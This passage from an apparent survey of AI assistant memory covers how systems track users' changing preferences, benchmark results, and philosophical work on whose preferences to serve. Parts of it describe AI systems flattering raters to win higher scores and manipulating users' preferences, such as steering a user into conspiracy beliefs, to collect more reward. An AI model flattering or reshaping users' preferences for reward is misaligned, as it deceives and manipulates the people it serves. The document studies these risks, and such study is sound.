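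The half-lives are short. Even with a half-life of 19 days, a fact from 400 days ago keeps less than one part in two million of its original weight, so separate half-lives alone would not preserve the note about Ruth's allergy. The system also lets age count for more in some categories than in others. In the researchers' tests, making the half-lives up to four times longer or shorter barely changed which notes the system retrieved for ten of the eleven categories.

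### What the categories add

Mullick and Tüzün tested Fortunate Recall on LifecycleBench, which they built from 18 months of conversations with each of 40 simulated users. Its 516 questions depend on whether a fact is still current. Fortunate Recall's retrieved notes passed on 76.9% of questions, compared with 70.5% for MemoryOS and 61% for mem0 with its default settings. When GPT-5.4 answered from each system's notes, 31.2% of its answers were fully correct with Fortunate Recall and 18.6% with mem0. Language models judged all the answers, and no human checked the results.

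In the earlier comparison, removing the categories made no statistically significant difference to correctness but doubled the rate of confabulation, or answers that the notes did not support. The version without categories also lacked other features, including the search that retrieves extra notes from the category a request seems to concern, so the missing categories may not explain the whole increase.

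The confabulation result also failed to replicate on BEAM. In one run of 280 questions, the system confabulated 84 times with a single category and 72 times with all eleven. In a repeat run, the figures were 76 and 75. Categories did help the system resolve contradictions on BEAM. It resolved 29 of 70 with eleven categories and 19 with one. Seven categories gave about as many correct answers overall as eleven.

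The slot labels matter more than the category labels and are easier to get wrong. When the researchers deliberately corrupted 10% of the slot labels, the overlap between the notes retrieved before and after fell to between 76% and 84%, compared with 92% when they corrupted 10% of the category labels. The system also detected only 19 of 40 requests to forget something.

A slot can also be too narrow. Suppose an assistant files "Ruth eats meat" under her diet and "Ruth likes the steakhouse on Mill Street" under her favourite restaurants. When she becomes vegetarian, the new fact supersedes only the first of these. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, address this by linking memories that depend on one another. When new evidence supersedes a memory, their system flags the claims it supported for verification and marks decisions based on those claims as historical, so the assistant can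 still use them to answer questions about the past. The steakhouse note would need checking, and an old plan to celebrate Ruth's birthday there would become historical.

In a test with 300 questions, removing this chain of updates raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test also supplied the correct links between memories, which a real assistant would have to infer. A wrong link could lower its confidence in a preference that has not changed.

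### Separate decay rates inside a model

Giving each category of fact its own half-life assumes that a fact's category predicts how long it will last. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, tested a version of this assumption in a system that stores memories in a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, instead of in notes. They left the original model unchanged and gave each user a small adapter, a set of extra weights. The adapter has 32 columns of weights in each layer, and each category of fact occupies two of them, so there are 496 possible pairs.

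Storing a fact means training its two columns for between 20 and 150 steps. More steps leave a stronger trace. Each column then shrinks by its own factor:

new weights = old weights × e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the number of days since the last event, and τ is one of five values from 25 to 20,000 days, which give half-lives from about 17 days to about 38 years. A small neural network, the controller, takes each new fact, the user's history and the current state of the memory as input. It determines whether to store the fact, how deeply to write it and which τ to use. A second adapter, trained beforehand, returns the stored value if the trace is strong and "Unknown" if it is weak.

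The researchers generated 909 simulated user histories, each covering two to four years, and tested the system on 15 users it had not seen in training. The system had to return a fact while it was valid and answer "Unknown" after it expired. Its accuracy, averaged over five kinds of memory, was 0.60 when the researchers supplied the right location for every fact and 0.56 when the system had to find the location itself. A version given the facts' true lifespans scored 0.65.

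Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when all columns shared one decay rate. It fell most for short-lived facts, such as what someone had for lunch, dropping from 0.59 to 0.24 because the system kept returning expired values. For long-lasting facts, the single rate raised accuracy from 0.39 to 0.57.

Separate decay rates worked badly for long-lasting facts because facts share columns. When the controller stores a new fact, it replaces the decay rate of both columns, which also changes the rate for any older fact stored there. If a note about Ruth's lunch shares a column with her allergy, the allergy starts to fade at the lunch's rate. The long-lasting facts that the system failed to return had last been stored 537 days earlier on average, compared with 18.5 days for those it returned. The design therefore tends to lose facts such as an allergy that Ruth mentioned once, 400 days ago. Always keeping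 the longer of the two rates protected long-lasting facts but stopped short-lived ones from expiring. Giving long-lasting facts their own columns worked better, raising the share of valid ones that the system returned from 33% to 70%, but it doubled the size of each user's memory to 22 megabytes.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also estimated how well a statement's content could predict its stability. The best possible predictor would explain about 36% of the variation in stability (R² = 0.36), and the predictor they trained explained 22% (R² = 0.22). The same statement can be lasting for one user and temporary for another. "I'm working from home on Fridays", for example, might describe a permanent arrangement or a single month.

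Content still helps, since removing it from the controller's inputs lowered accuracy from 0.60 to 0.47, while removing the user's history lowered it only to 0.58. The 0.36 figure also depends on the simulation, in which users differed by design in how stable their habits were, and placeholders such as "FRUIT_4" replaced specific values, removing clues that real statements would contain. Even so, the result is a reason to treat a category's half-life as a first guess and revise it with evidence about the particular user.

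### Records of evidence, scope and status

HabitusMem, the system from Lu and colleagues, stores no decay rate at all. Its writer produces records with four fields:

claim | evidence | scope | status

Each record contains a claim about the user, the messages that support it as evidence, the scope in which it applies, and a status of active, superseded or retracted. "Retracted" means that the user has asked the assistant to stop using the information. A retracted preference may still be true, and the record keeps enough detail for the assistant to recognise and avoid the topic.

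The records are meant to approximate a belief about the user's current preferences. In theory, the assistant would update this belief as a hidden Markov model does. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Ruth has become vegetarian since her last conversation. If she has, there is a 20% chance that she will mention it. If she hasn't, there is a 0.01% chance that she will say something the assistant mistakes for such an announcement. After she says that she is vegetarian, the probability that it is true is:

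(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 95%

In the earlier change-point example, one vegetarian order raised the probability of a change to only 18%. Lu and colleagues trained a language model to write HabitusMem's records directly, without calculating such probabilities, so the evidence field indicates only roughly how certain a claim is.

HabitusMem also writes its records after seeing the user's request. The researchers illustrate the advantage with two independent yes/no facts and a memory that can hold only one of them. If the writer sees the request first, it can always store the fact the user is asking about. If it has to choose beforehand, it will store the wrong one half the time and the reader will have to guess, so the error rate is at least 25%.

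Lu and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 contains 5,000 multiple-choice questions about simulated users. VitaBench 2.0 contains 771 tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1. They used two models as the agent that answers the questions or carries out the tasks.

| Memory | PersonaMem-v2, Qwen | PersonaMem-v2, DeepSeek | VitaBench 2.0, Qwen | VitaBench 2.0, DeepSeek |
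|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 26.6% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Best other compact memory | 48.9% | 43.8% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Full history | 56.9% | 52.7% | 0.34 | 0.31 |

HabitusMem beat every other compact memory, but the full history gave more accurate answers on PersonaMem-v2. Part of the records' advantage is that they are shorter. On that benchmark, the agent received a median of 515 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 31,855. The writer still has to read part of the history for each new request, and took about 17 seconds each time on one graphics processor.

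Most of the gain in answering came from training the writer to use the request. Accuracy fell to about 40% with Qwen and 34% with DeepSeek when the writer couldn't see the request. The evidence, scope and status fields added only 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points over plain text. Leaving out the training on revising old records made little difference, raising accuracy by 0.7 points with Qwen and lowering it by 1.1 with DeepSeek. One likely reason is that HabitusMem, in use, writes new records from the original messages whenever the history or the request changes, rather than revising stored ones. A mistake about which preference is current therefore need not carry over to the next request.

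An agent may fail to follow a change in preference even when the memory marks it correctly. In ten small tests with superseded preferences, Qwen and DeepSeek each chose the right answer nine times. In ten tests with retracted preferences, the writer recorded the retraction every time, but Qwen answered correctly only once and DeepSeek twice. In ten tests of scope, where a preference applied only with a partner present and the user was alone, Qwen answered correctly every time and DeepSeek twice.

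### Ruth's preferences as records

On 1 December, a writer that understood Ruth's history could produce these records:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to peanuts | One statement, 400 days ago | All her food | Active |
| Wants short replies | Requests nearly every week | All replies | Active |
| Is vegetarian | One statement last month | Her own meals | Active |
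| Likes beef stew | Many earlier choices | Her own meals | Superseded by vegetarian diet |
| Wants plain rice and soup | Three weeks of requests | While ill | Active |
| Wants gift ideas | Requests last December | December | Active |

If Ruth asks for a dinner suggestion tonight, the writer should pass on the allergy, the vegetarian diet and the wish for short replies. The allergy's age is not a reason to omit it. The rice and soup are more recent, but the writer should leave them out because Ruth is no longer ill. If she asks for help with Christmas shopping, the writer should pass on last year's gift requests. If she asks what she used to cook in winter, it can use the beef stew.

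Two of these records depend on inferences that the writer might not make. If Ruth never mentioned that she was ill, the writer could give rice and soup a scope of "always". The assistant might then suggest bland dinners until her later orders showed that she had gone back to spicy food. The December scope is also uncertain, because the writer has seen only one December.

Even Ruth's peanut allergy may go unrecorded. The writer can process only a limited amount of text, so for long histories on VitaBench 2.0 it received only the beginning and the most recent interactions. If Ruth has used the assistant for several years, her only remark about peanuts could fall in the omitted middle, leaving the writer no evidence of the allergy.

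## How well current assistants keep up with changing users

After Ruth becomes vegetarian, her assistant can fail her in three ways. It may not detect the change. It may record the change but still retrieve an old note about beef stew when she asks for a dinner suggestion. Or it may retrieve the right note and suggest a steakhouse anyway. Several 2026 benchmarks help distinguish these failures, though nearly all use simulated users.

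### Scores over one week and three months

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced Memora, a benchmark built on simulated conversations with ten invented professionals. Each user has about 155 conversations in the one-week version and 1,991 in the three-month version, and keeps adding, changing and withdrawing preferences, goals and records such as expenses. The 600 questions cover three tasks: remembering, such as listing the user's to-dos; reasoning, such as working out what is left of a grocery budget; and recommending, such as suggesting a film after the user has tired of a director.

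Many tests give full marks to an answer that contains the right information, even if it also relies on outdated information. Memora subtracts a penalty:

score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))

*P* is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and *F* is the share of outdated facts that it avoids. λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of required and outdated facts, so the penalty equals the number of outdated facts used divided by the number of facts checked. For example, a week of dinners for Ruth might need to reflect three current preferences and avoid one old one. A plan that reflects all three but includes beef stew scores 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, which is high given that Ruth is a vegetarian.

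The researchers tested four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each reading as much of the history as it could take in at once. They also tested six memory systems, all of which used the older GPT-4o-mini to write answers. The table gives average scores out of 100, with the four models' extended reasoning switched off.

| Task | System | One week | One month | Three months |
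|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | Memory systems | 57 | 33 | 29 |
| Remembering | Models reading the history | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Recommending | Memory systems | 53 | 45 | 40 |
| Recommending | Models reading the history | 48 | 47 | 50 |
| Reasoning | Memory systems | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasoning | Models reading the history | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The memory systems' scores on remembering fell by about half as the history grew. The models' recommendations held up better, probably because many suggestions can suit a user's general tastes.

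Outdated memories explain only part of the decline. Across the three tasks, the memory systems' average score fell by about 55 points out of 300. About 43 of those points were lost because answers included fewer current facts, and only 11 because of larger penalties for outdated ones. Still, the penalties rose from 12% to 29% of the points earned for current facts. They mattered most for recommendations. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong recommendations from the best memory system and attributed 16 to outdated preferences.

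### Keeping stable facts and replacing changed ones

The benchmark *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates 15 months of activity for each of ten users across 16 applications, including shopping, fitness and social media. A memory system has to infer each user's profile from an average of 1,772 events. The profile changes for reasons such as a new job or the start of winter. At the end of each quarter, five memory systems had to describe the user's current attributes, habits and preferences, and then use them in tasks such as setting search filters.

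Accuracy in describing users fell by 4 to 17 percentage points between the first quarter and the fifth. It fell most for preferences, by 11 to 27 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that each preference leaves only faint traces in many small choices, and that unrelated events gradually obscure those traces.

No system was best both at keeping facts that stayed true and at replacing facts that changed. A-Mem, which links and merges related notes, was best at retaining unchanged habits by the end, but its accuracy on preferences that had just changed fell from 89% in the second quarter to 39% in the fifth. HippoRAG2 stores new statements beside old ones, and its accuracy on changed preferences fell less, from 88% to 63%. The researchers argue that repeated events reinforce A-Mem's notes about a habit, while merging blurs the boundary between an old preference and a new one.

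A third system, SimpleMem, condenses related memories into summaries. From a single email, it correctly inferred that one user liked to learn from technical white papers and webinars. By the fifth quarter, many records of workshops and cooking had crowded that email out, and the system described the user as a hands-on learner.

Xie and colleagues also asked a language model to classify 300 failures per system on each of the two kinds of task. In over 93% of these failures, the evidence cited for the answer was irrelevant, incomplete or ambiguous. They conclude that better memory would help far more than a better answering model.

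That figure probably overstates the role of memory. In one task, the assistant learns only that it is 9:15 on Sunday and that the user has just poured a coffee, and it should remind them of their weekly budget review at 9:30. The five systems scored 52% to 57% when asked to describe such habits, but only 5% to 10% when they had to bring up the right one unprompted. The researchers themselves say this gap is not a memory failure. A search for memories about Sunday coffee will rarely find a budget review unless the assistant first works out that the time of day matters. The classification still treats the missing evidence as a failure of the memory system.

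### Changes that users only imply

Users often change without saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions breaking a leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer it. STALE contains 400 such scenarios, set in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half, the new remark concerns the same matter as the old one, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one matter affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute.

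Each scenario comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another assumes it does, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as help with this week's commute. The table shows the share of each type that systems handled correctly.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
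|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37% | 1% | 16% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68% |

LightMem, an existing memory system, mostly failed to detect changes when they arrived. While storing a new remark, it found the old memory among the three closest matches in about 60% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those memories for an update. Both versions therefore stayed in memory as though current.

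Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to detect changes by checking each new remark against the memories it could affect, including those on other subjects, and marking each memory as current, outdated or uncertain. With the same underlying model, this raised the overall score from 9% to 68%. But CUPMem handled only 38% of ordinary requests correctly, and these are the closest to everyday use.

Every scenario in STALE contains a change, so STALE rewards systems that readily assume change and does not penalise them for discarding facts that are still true. Some of the expected inferences are also doubtful. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved, but the user might be on holiday. The false-assumption questions are even less realistic, because a real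 user who says she rides every day is giving the assistant new evidence that she does.

### Old preferences that reach the model

Even when a user clearly states a change, the old preference can end up in the prompt, the text that the assistant gives to the language model. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) measured how often this happens by inspecting prompts before the model answered. When the memory did not link each revision to the entry it replaced, 70.3% of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, usually beside the current one, but no prompts did when the memory linked them correctly.

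Making those links automatically is difficult. In more open-ended conversations from another benchmark, language models matched at most 6.2% of revisions to the right entry. Linking too eagerly can also attach updates to the wrong entry. When the researchers deliberately did this to 20% of updates, 22.5% of requests lost their current value.

An outdated fact can mislead a model that also has the correct one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. When the statements were the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated fact cut accuracy to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for the larger Qwen3-14B.

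The effect may be smaller for preferences. The statements were about the world, and the "outdated" ones were often true, such as that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models had to set aside what they had learned in training as well as an earlier statement. A model's training would give it no reason to choose oat milk over soy for Ruth's coffee.

### One user's drifting diet

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark of food orders and travel bookings on which HabitusMem was tested, includes a case that shows how two kinds of memory handle a series of changes. The simulated user, a 26-year-old woman in the Chinese city of Jinzhou, switches from spicy to light Cantonese food in March 2027, starts to like durian that summer, and later gives up pork. One memory is a summary that a language model rewrites after each batch of new interactions, with instructions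 to update anything those interactions contradict. The other keeps the original records and retrieves up to eight passages that resemble the current request.

In June, the summary included her switch to light food, while the retrieved passages were mostly spicy orders from 2026. In September, she asked for a Cantonese sweet soup. The top retrieved passage was a spicy Sichuan order from 2023, but another mentioned durian, and the assistant using these passages chose a durian soup. It still failed the task because the shop was rated 4.0, and she had long wanted only shops rated at least 4.3. The summary included that rule, and the assistant using the summary chose a shop rated 5.0.

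So the order failed because the assistant lost a stable preference, not because it followed an outdated one. A request for sweet soup doesn't resemble a rule about shop ratings, so a similarity search is likely to miss the rule. Chen and colleagues chose these tasks because the memory methods gave different results on them, and the difference across all 56 users was smaller. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.45 out of 1 with the summary, 0.43 with retrieval and 0.50 with the full history.

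Mishra and Mishra (2026) also found in *When Does Memory Help?* that a rewritten summary worked better than retrieval. In their tasks, a user states a fact, revises it in a later session, and then makes a request that depends on the latest version. Across three models and three kinds of work, success rates ranged from 30% to 95% with retrieval and from 80% to 100% with a rewritten summary.

This seems to contradict *DynamicMem*, where merging memories made changed preferences harder to recover. The length of the histories may explain the difference. Mishra and Mishra's tasks involved five sessions and an explicit revision, which is easy to carry into a new summary. In *DynamicMem*, the merging systems also handled changed preferences well at first and fell behind only as months of indirect evidence accumulated.

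### Correct preferences that assistants do not act on

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of simulated users. It tested each preference with a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and with a request that depended on the preference without mentioning it, such as planning a spring picnic. When users had stated their preferences explicitly, 15 of the 16 systems recalled more than 80% of them. But even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% when it read the whole history and 55% with Mem0. The rate was lowest for health-related preferences, which is worrying for someone with Ruth's allergy.

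The scoring may understate how often systems acted correctly. An answer passed only if it reflected the preference better than an answer from the same model without memory. If the model would have suggested a meat-free dinner to anyone, suggesting one to Ruth might not pass.

Recalling a preference when asked also doesn't mean that the assistant had it available for the later request. Feng and colleagues reran 722 cases in which Mem0 had passed the direct question and failed the request:

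- In 31%, supplying the original conversation fixed the answer, so the search had missed it.
- In another 53%, the conversation was not enough but a plain statement of the preference was, so the model had failed to extract the preference from the conversation.
- In the remaining 16%, the model disregarded even the plain statement.

Only the last group clearly held the right preference and failed to act on it. For most of the others, a better search or clearer notes might have been enough.

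Mishra and Mishra measured this failure more directly with an "ignore rate", the share of tasks in which the agent had the correct information in its prompt but did not use it. When facts had changed, the retrieval system supplied the latest value in 55 tasks, and GPT-4.1 mini acted on it in 30, for an ignore rate of 45%. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because a human check of 100 cases found seven in which the agent had used the information but the scoring program missed it. Old values often appeared beside the new ones, so in some of these failures the agent confused the two. But agents also ignored facts in up to half of the tasks that required several facts, even when they had a complete transcript and no values had changed.

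In customer-support tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the refund a customer had renegotiated, then asked for a supervisor's approval because the only evidence for it was the customer's word. The benchmark counted this as a failure, although declining to act can be reasonable.

Two other results suggest that correct records alone will not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the user's true preferences, DeepSeek models still averaged 53 out of 100 on VitaBench 2.0 and Claude models 51, although some of their errors came from using tools badly. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a method that revises a draft answer to fit the user's updated situation. The method scored 0.736 on STALE, up from 0.686 for an earlier version, but did not help on a harder set of cases.

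### What simulated users leave out

Simulation gives researchers a definite answer key, since they know exactly when each preference changed. But they also decide how often preferences change, and their choices differ enormously. Each day, Memora's users have about 22 conversations and update or withdraw nearly five pieces of information. Users in *DynamicMem* average about 38 changes in 15 months. Users in VitaBench 2.0 average about 48 changes over more than four years, and three-quarters of those changes are new preferences that replace nothing. The benchmarks count different things, but that can't explain the whole difference.

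The share of preferences that change in a test can determine which assistant scores best. Suppose one assistant replaces 90% of changed preferences but wrongly drops 5% of unchanged ones, while a more cautious assistant replaces 60% and wrongly drops 1%. If half the preferences have changed, the first is right 92.5% of the time and the second 79.5%. If only 5% have changed, the cautious assistant is right about 97% of the time and the first about 95%. The surveys of human attitudes found far more stability than most of these benchmarks assume, although they covered different topics.

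Deng and Sinchaisri had revised 80% of the facts in their test. To check how much this affected their result, they reweighted the data as if 70% of the facts had never changed. The advantage of linking revisions shrank but remained large, with 88% of prompts free of errors compared with 60%.

Simulated users may also leave more evidence of their changes than real ones do. Memora checks that each change appears clearly in a conversation, and *DynamicMem* ensures that every change produces at least one series of events. If Ruth gave up meat but cooked from her own recipe books, her assistant would have no sign of the change.

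Uddin and colleagues argue that systems that fail in simulation are unlikely to cope with real users, who are less predictable. This is plausible when users give vague or contradictory signals. But few real users revise five things a day, so they may be easier to keep up with in that respect.

The scores may also understate what assistants can do now. The memory systems in Memora, STALE and *Know It, Act on It* all used GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, and none of these benchmarks tested the memory that OpenAI introduced in June 2026 or Anthropic's August update. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher than GPT-4o-mini on STALE, which suggests that a better model can help a lot. But newer models don't remove every weakness. Mishra and Mishra found that Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75% of the time on revised facts when it used retrieval, compared with 100% when it used a rewritten summary.

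Real user histories would show how often preferences change, how many changes people announce, and how many apparent changes are temporary. They are hard to obtain because they are private, and labelling months of someone's conversations is expensive. Some studies do use real data. Chen and colleagues cite AlpsBench, a 2026 benchmark of memory for real dialogues, and the DRACULA study asked users of a research tool to make the same kind of choice twice.

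Even a complete log would not establish what a user wants, because her messages are only signals of it. Researchers would also have to ask her at intervals, as the attitude surveys did, and repeat some questions within a session to measure noise. They could then compare her answers with the assistant's estimate of her preferences on the same day. If Ruth said in March that she was vegetarian again after a month of eating fish, such a study could show whether the assistant had detected either change, and whether it had misclassified the month of fish as a new diet.

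## Which changes an assistant should follow, and when it should ask

Benchmarks such as *HorizonBench* (2026) test whether an assistant can update its beliefs about a user as well as retrieve what the user said. Even an assistant with a perfect score would have to decide which wishes to follow when a user's earlier and later ones conflict. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes of preference, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. An assistant can't tell the two kinds apart just by tracking preferences more accurately.

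*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Time decay favours the later request, and so does a rule that new statements replace old ones. But Alice made the first request to overrule requests like the second. If an assistant always followed the latest statement, instructions like hers would have no effect.

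### Three ways to judge the same outcome

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects her judgements, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world:

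P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Two cognitive states can give the same action different rewards, and the model leaves open which of them should count.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates each step at 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories. As a believer, he rates them at −100 and 100. Over ten steps, starting from his natural state, the totals are:

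| Whose preferences judge each step | System always does nothing | System always shows the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at that moment | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

A system that serves Bob's momentary preferences converts him, accepting a loss of 100 on the first step to gain 100 on each of the other nine. It would leave him alone if there were only two steps, but would convert him if there were three or more. A system that serves his final preferences would convert him even if there were only one step.

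Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him here. But if he had started as a believer, the system would keep showing him the theories, and would try to convert him back if he ever stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Serving initial preferences can also give a system a reason to change someone. Their example is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike a poet's life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

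These rules resemble existing training methods. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks as they happen come close to serving momentary preferences. Training language models on ratings that people give after reading an answer is closer to serving final preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest this could help explain why the models flatter people, since a flattered rater may give a higher score.

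The argument from momentary preferences that Bob is better off as a believer, if he really gains 100 a step, assumes that the two Bobs' ratings are on the same scale. If natural Bob could prevent his conversion by reporting a loss of 10,000, the believer could respond by reporting a larger gain, and nothing in the model determines whose figures are right.

Carroll and colleagues give a more appealing example with the same ratings as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people who object to converting Bob would accept nudging Diana. Any rule that uses only the ratings has to treat the two cases alike, just as any decay curve had to treat the two coffee histories alike. To distinguish them, a designer needs to consider how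 the change comes about.

### Doing nothing is not neutral

Carroll and colleagues examined eight objectives in all. Besides the three above, a system could serve:

- the preferences the person would have had without the system
- her momentary preferences, provided the system does not alter how they develop
- her preferences about the next step alone
- one set of preferences that the designer considers correct
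- every set of preferences she could come to have.

All eight approaches either rewarded unwanted influence or were too cautious to be practical. For example, a recommender that looks only one step ahead can still use clickbait, because the clicks come immediately and users lose trust later.

The last objective, which the researchers propose themselves, permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. In Alice's case, ordering the burger fails because her earlier self objects, so the assistant does nothing. But her earlier self asked the assistant to refuse, so the rule favours her earlier preferences even though it was meant to be neutral.

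These small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The result is stronger because the examples assume that the system knows all the preferences involved, so better measurement would not remove the conflict.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) reach a different conclusion in a later version of *Constructive Alignment*, where they reply to Carroll and colleagues that influence is neither bad nor avoidable and that a rule which only guards against it ends in triviality. They propose governing how AI systems influence people, so that preferences develop without manipulation and in ways people endorse on reflection. They also divide preferences into layers of immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Alice's burger might be a want and her diet a goal, which would be a reason to favour the older request. But people revise their goals too, and "order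 me a burger" could express either a craving or a considered decision to end the diet.

### How much weight past selves should get

Discounting old signals favours the present self. This makes sense when a system is estimating what someone wants now, because an old signal may be poor evidence of that. But it doesn't follow that the person's earlier wishes should have less authority. Alice's first request left no doubt about what she wanted at the time.

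Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a series of selves and proposes that each should decide by a weighted average of all their utilities, including those of future selves. With only a past and a present self, the formula is:

utility of an option = w × its utility to the past self + (1 − w) × its utility to the present self

Suppose Alice's past self rates a burger at −10 and a salad at 5, while her present self rates them at 6 and 2. The salad wins if *w* is above 4/19, or about 21%. Suppose also that a designer gives both selves a starting weight of one, then halves only the past self's weight every 30 days. The assistant would refuse her a burger on day 57 and order it on day 58, though nothing about Alice had changed overnight. The calculation also assumes the two selves' ratings are comparable, which is as doubtful for Alice as it was for Bob.

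One argument for favouring the present self is autonomy. A theory that held people to whatever plan once seemed best would never let them act on new preferences. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have so tight a grip. The present self may also be better informed. For example, Alice's doctor may have told her that an occasional burger will do no harm. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that preferences can also change through drift or deliberate choice, in which case the new ones are no better informed than the old.

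Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, offers another reason to discount the past. On this view, a person can be more or less connected to her earlier self, and her past commitments may bind her less as the connection weakens. This supports discounting by how much someone has changed, and elapsed time is only a rough guide to that. A promise from ten years ago could still bind someone who has hardly changed, while a religious conversion might weaken a promise made last month.

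The case against always following a person's current preference is clearest when that preference will soon change back. Pettigrew describes wanting at 1 pm to spend five minutes on social media, knowing that five minutes later he will want to spend thirty, and that by 1:31 he will prefer five again. If the current preference always decides, he spends thirty minutes, though he preferred five both before and after. An app that ends the session after five minutes prevents this, and Alice's first request served a similar purpose.

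Pettigrew contrasts temptation with adopting a child. A person may prefer life without children but expect to value parenthood more after adopting. Few people would dismiss the later preference as a lapse, because it lasts and comes with a profound change in their life. An assistant usually can't tell at first whether a change will last, but it can learn from earlier episodes. If Alice has ordered fast food on four Fridays and regretted it each Saturday, a fifth order is more likely to be temptation.

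Another test is which preferences the person wants to have. Alice may want a burger but wish she didn't, and in that case the test favours her earlier request. The test is less useful for big changes such as becoming a parent, because new parents will often want to have their new preferences too.

Pettigrew also argues that people can owe something to their past selves. Under the "Beneficiary Principle", someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by a past self should give that self's preferences some weight. If months of dieting restored Alice's health, the principle could apply to her. But the obligation would be hers, and it would take a further argument to show that her assistant should enforce it.

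### When the assistant has shaped the preference

Recent signals are less reliable when the assistant helped to produce them. Suppose Ruth likes curry and noodles equally, but her first few orders happened to be curry. The assistant therefore suggests curry nine times out of ten, and she usually accepts whatever it suggests. Her orders will look like evidence of a strong preference for curry, and she may eventually come to prefer it out of habit.

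Discounting can make this worse. With γ at 0.95 per dinner, the choices Ruth made on her own keep only 10% of their original weight after 45 dinners. Recording which dishes the assistant offered would help, because choosing curry when noodles weren't on offer is little evidence of which she prefers. But the record would not show whether she would have come to prefer curry anyway.

In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Brown and Agarwal (2024) studied this kind of feedback mathematically. In each round, a system shows a user a short menu and the user chooses one item. Past choices affect future preferences, and a discount factor makes older choices matter less. The discount factor describes the user's memory rather than the system's estimate.

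When memory is long and the strength of a preference stays within linear limits set by past choices, an algorithm can provably do nearly as well as the best fixed mix of items among almost all possible mixes. With short memory, a similar result holds if the system's losses do not change too often. The system can thus learn to steer a user's choices through the menus alone. "Best" is measured by losses that could represent a company's revenue as easily as the user's welfare, so a good result by this measure need not be good for the user.

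An assistant can also hold a user back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that estimates a user's values with an exponential average and pulls her towards that estimate. The user is also adapting to a changing society. If society changes at a steady speed *v*, then in the long run:

user's lag behind society = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

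assistant's lag behind the user = v / λ

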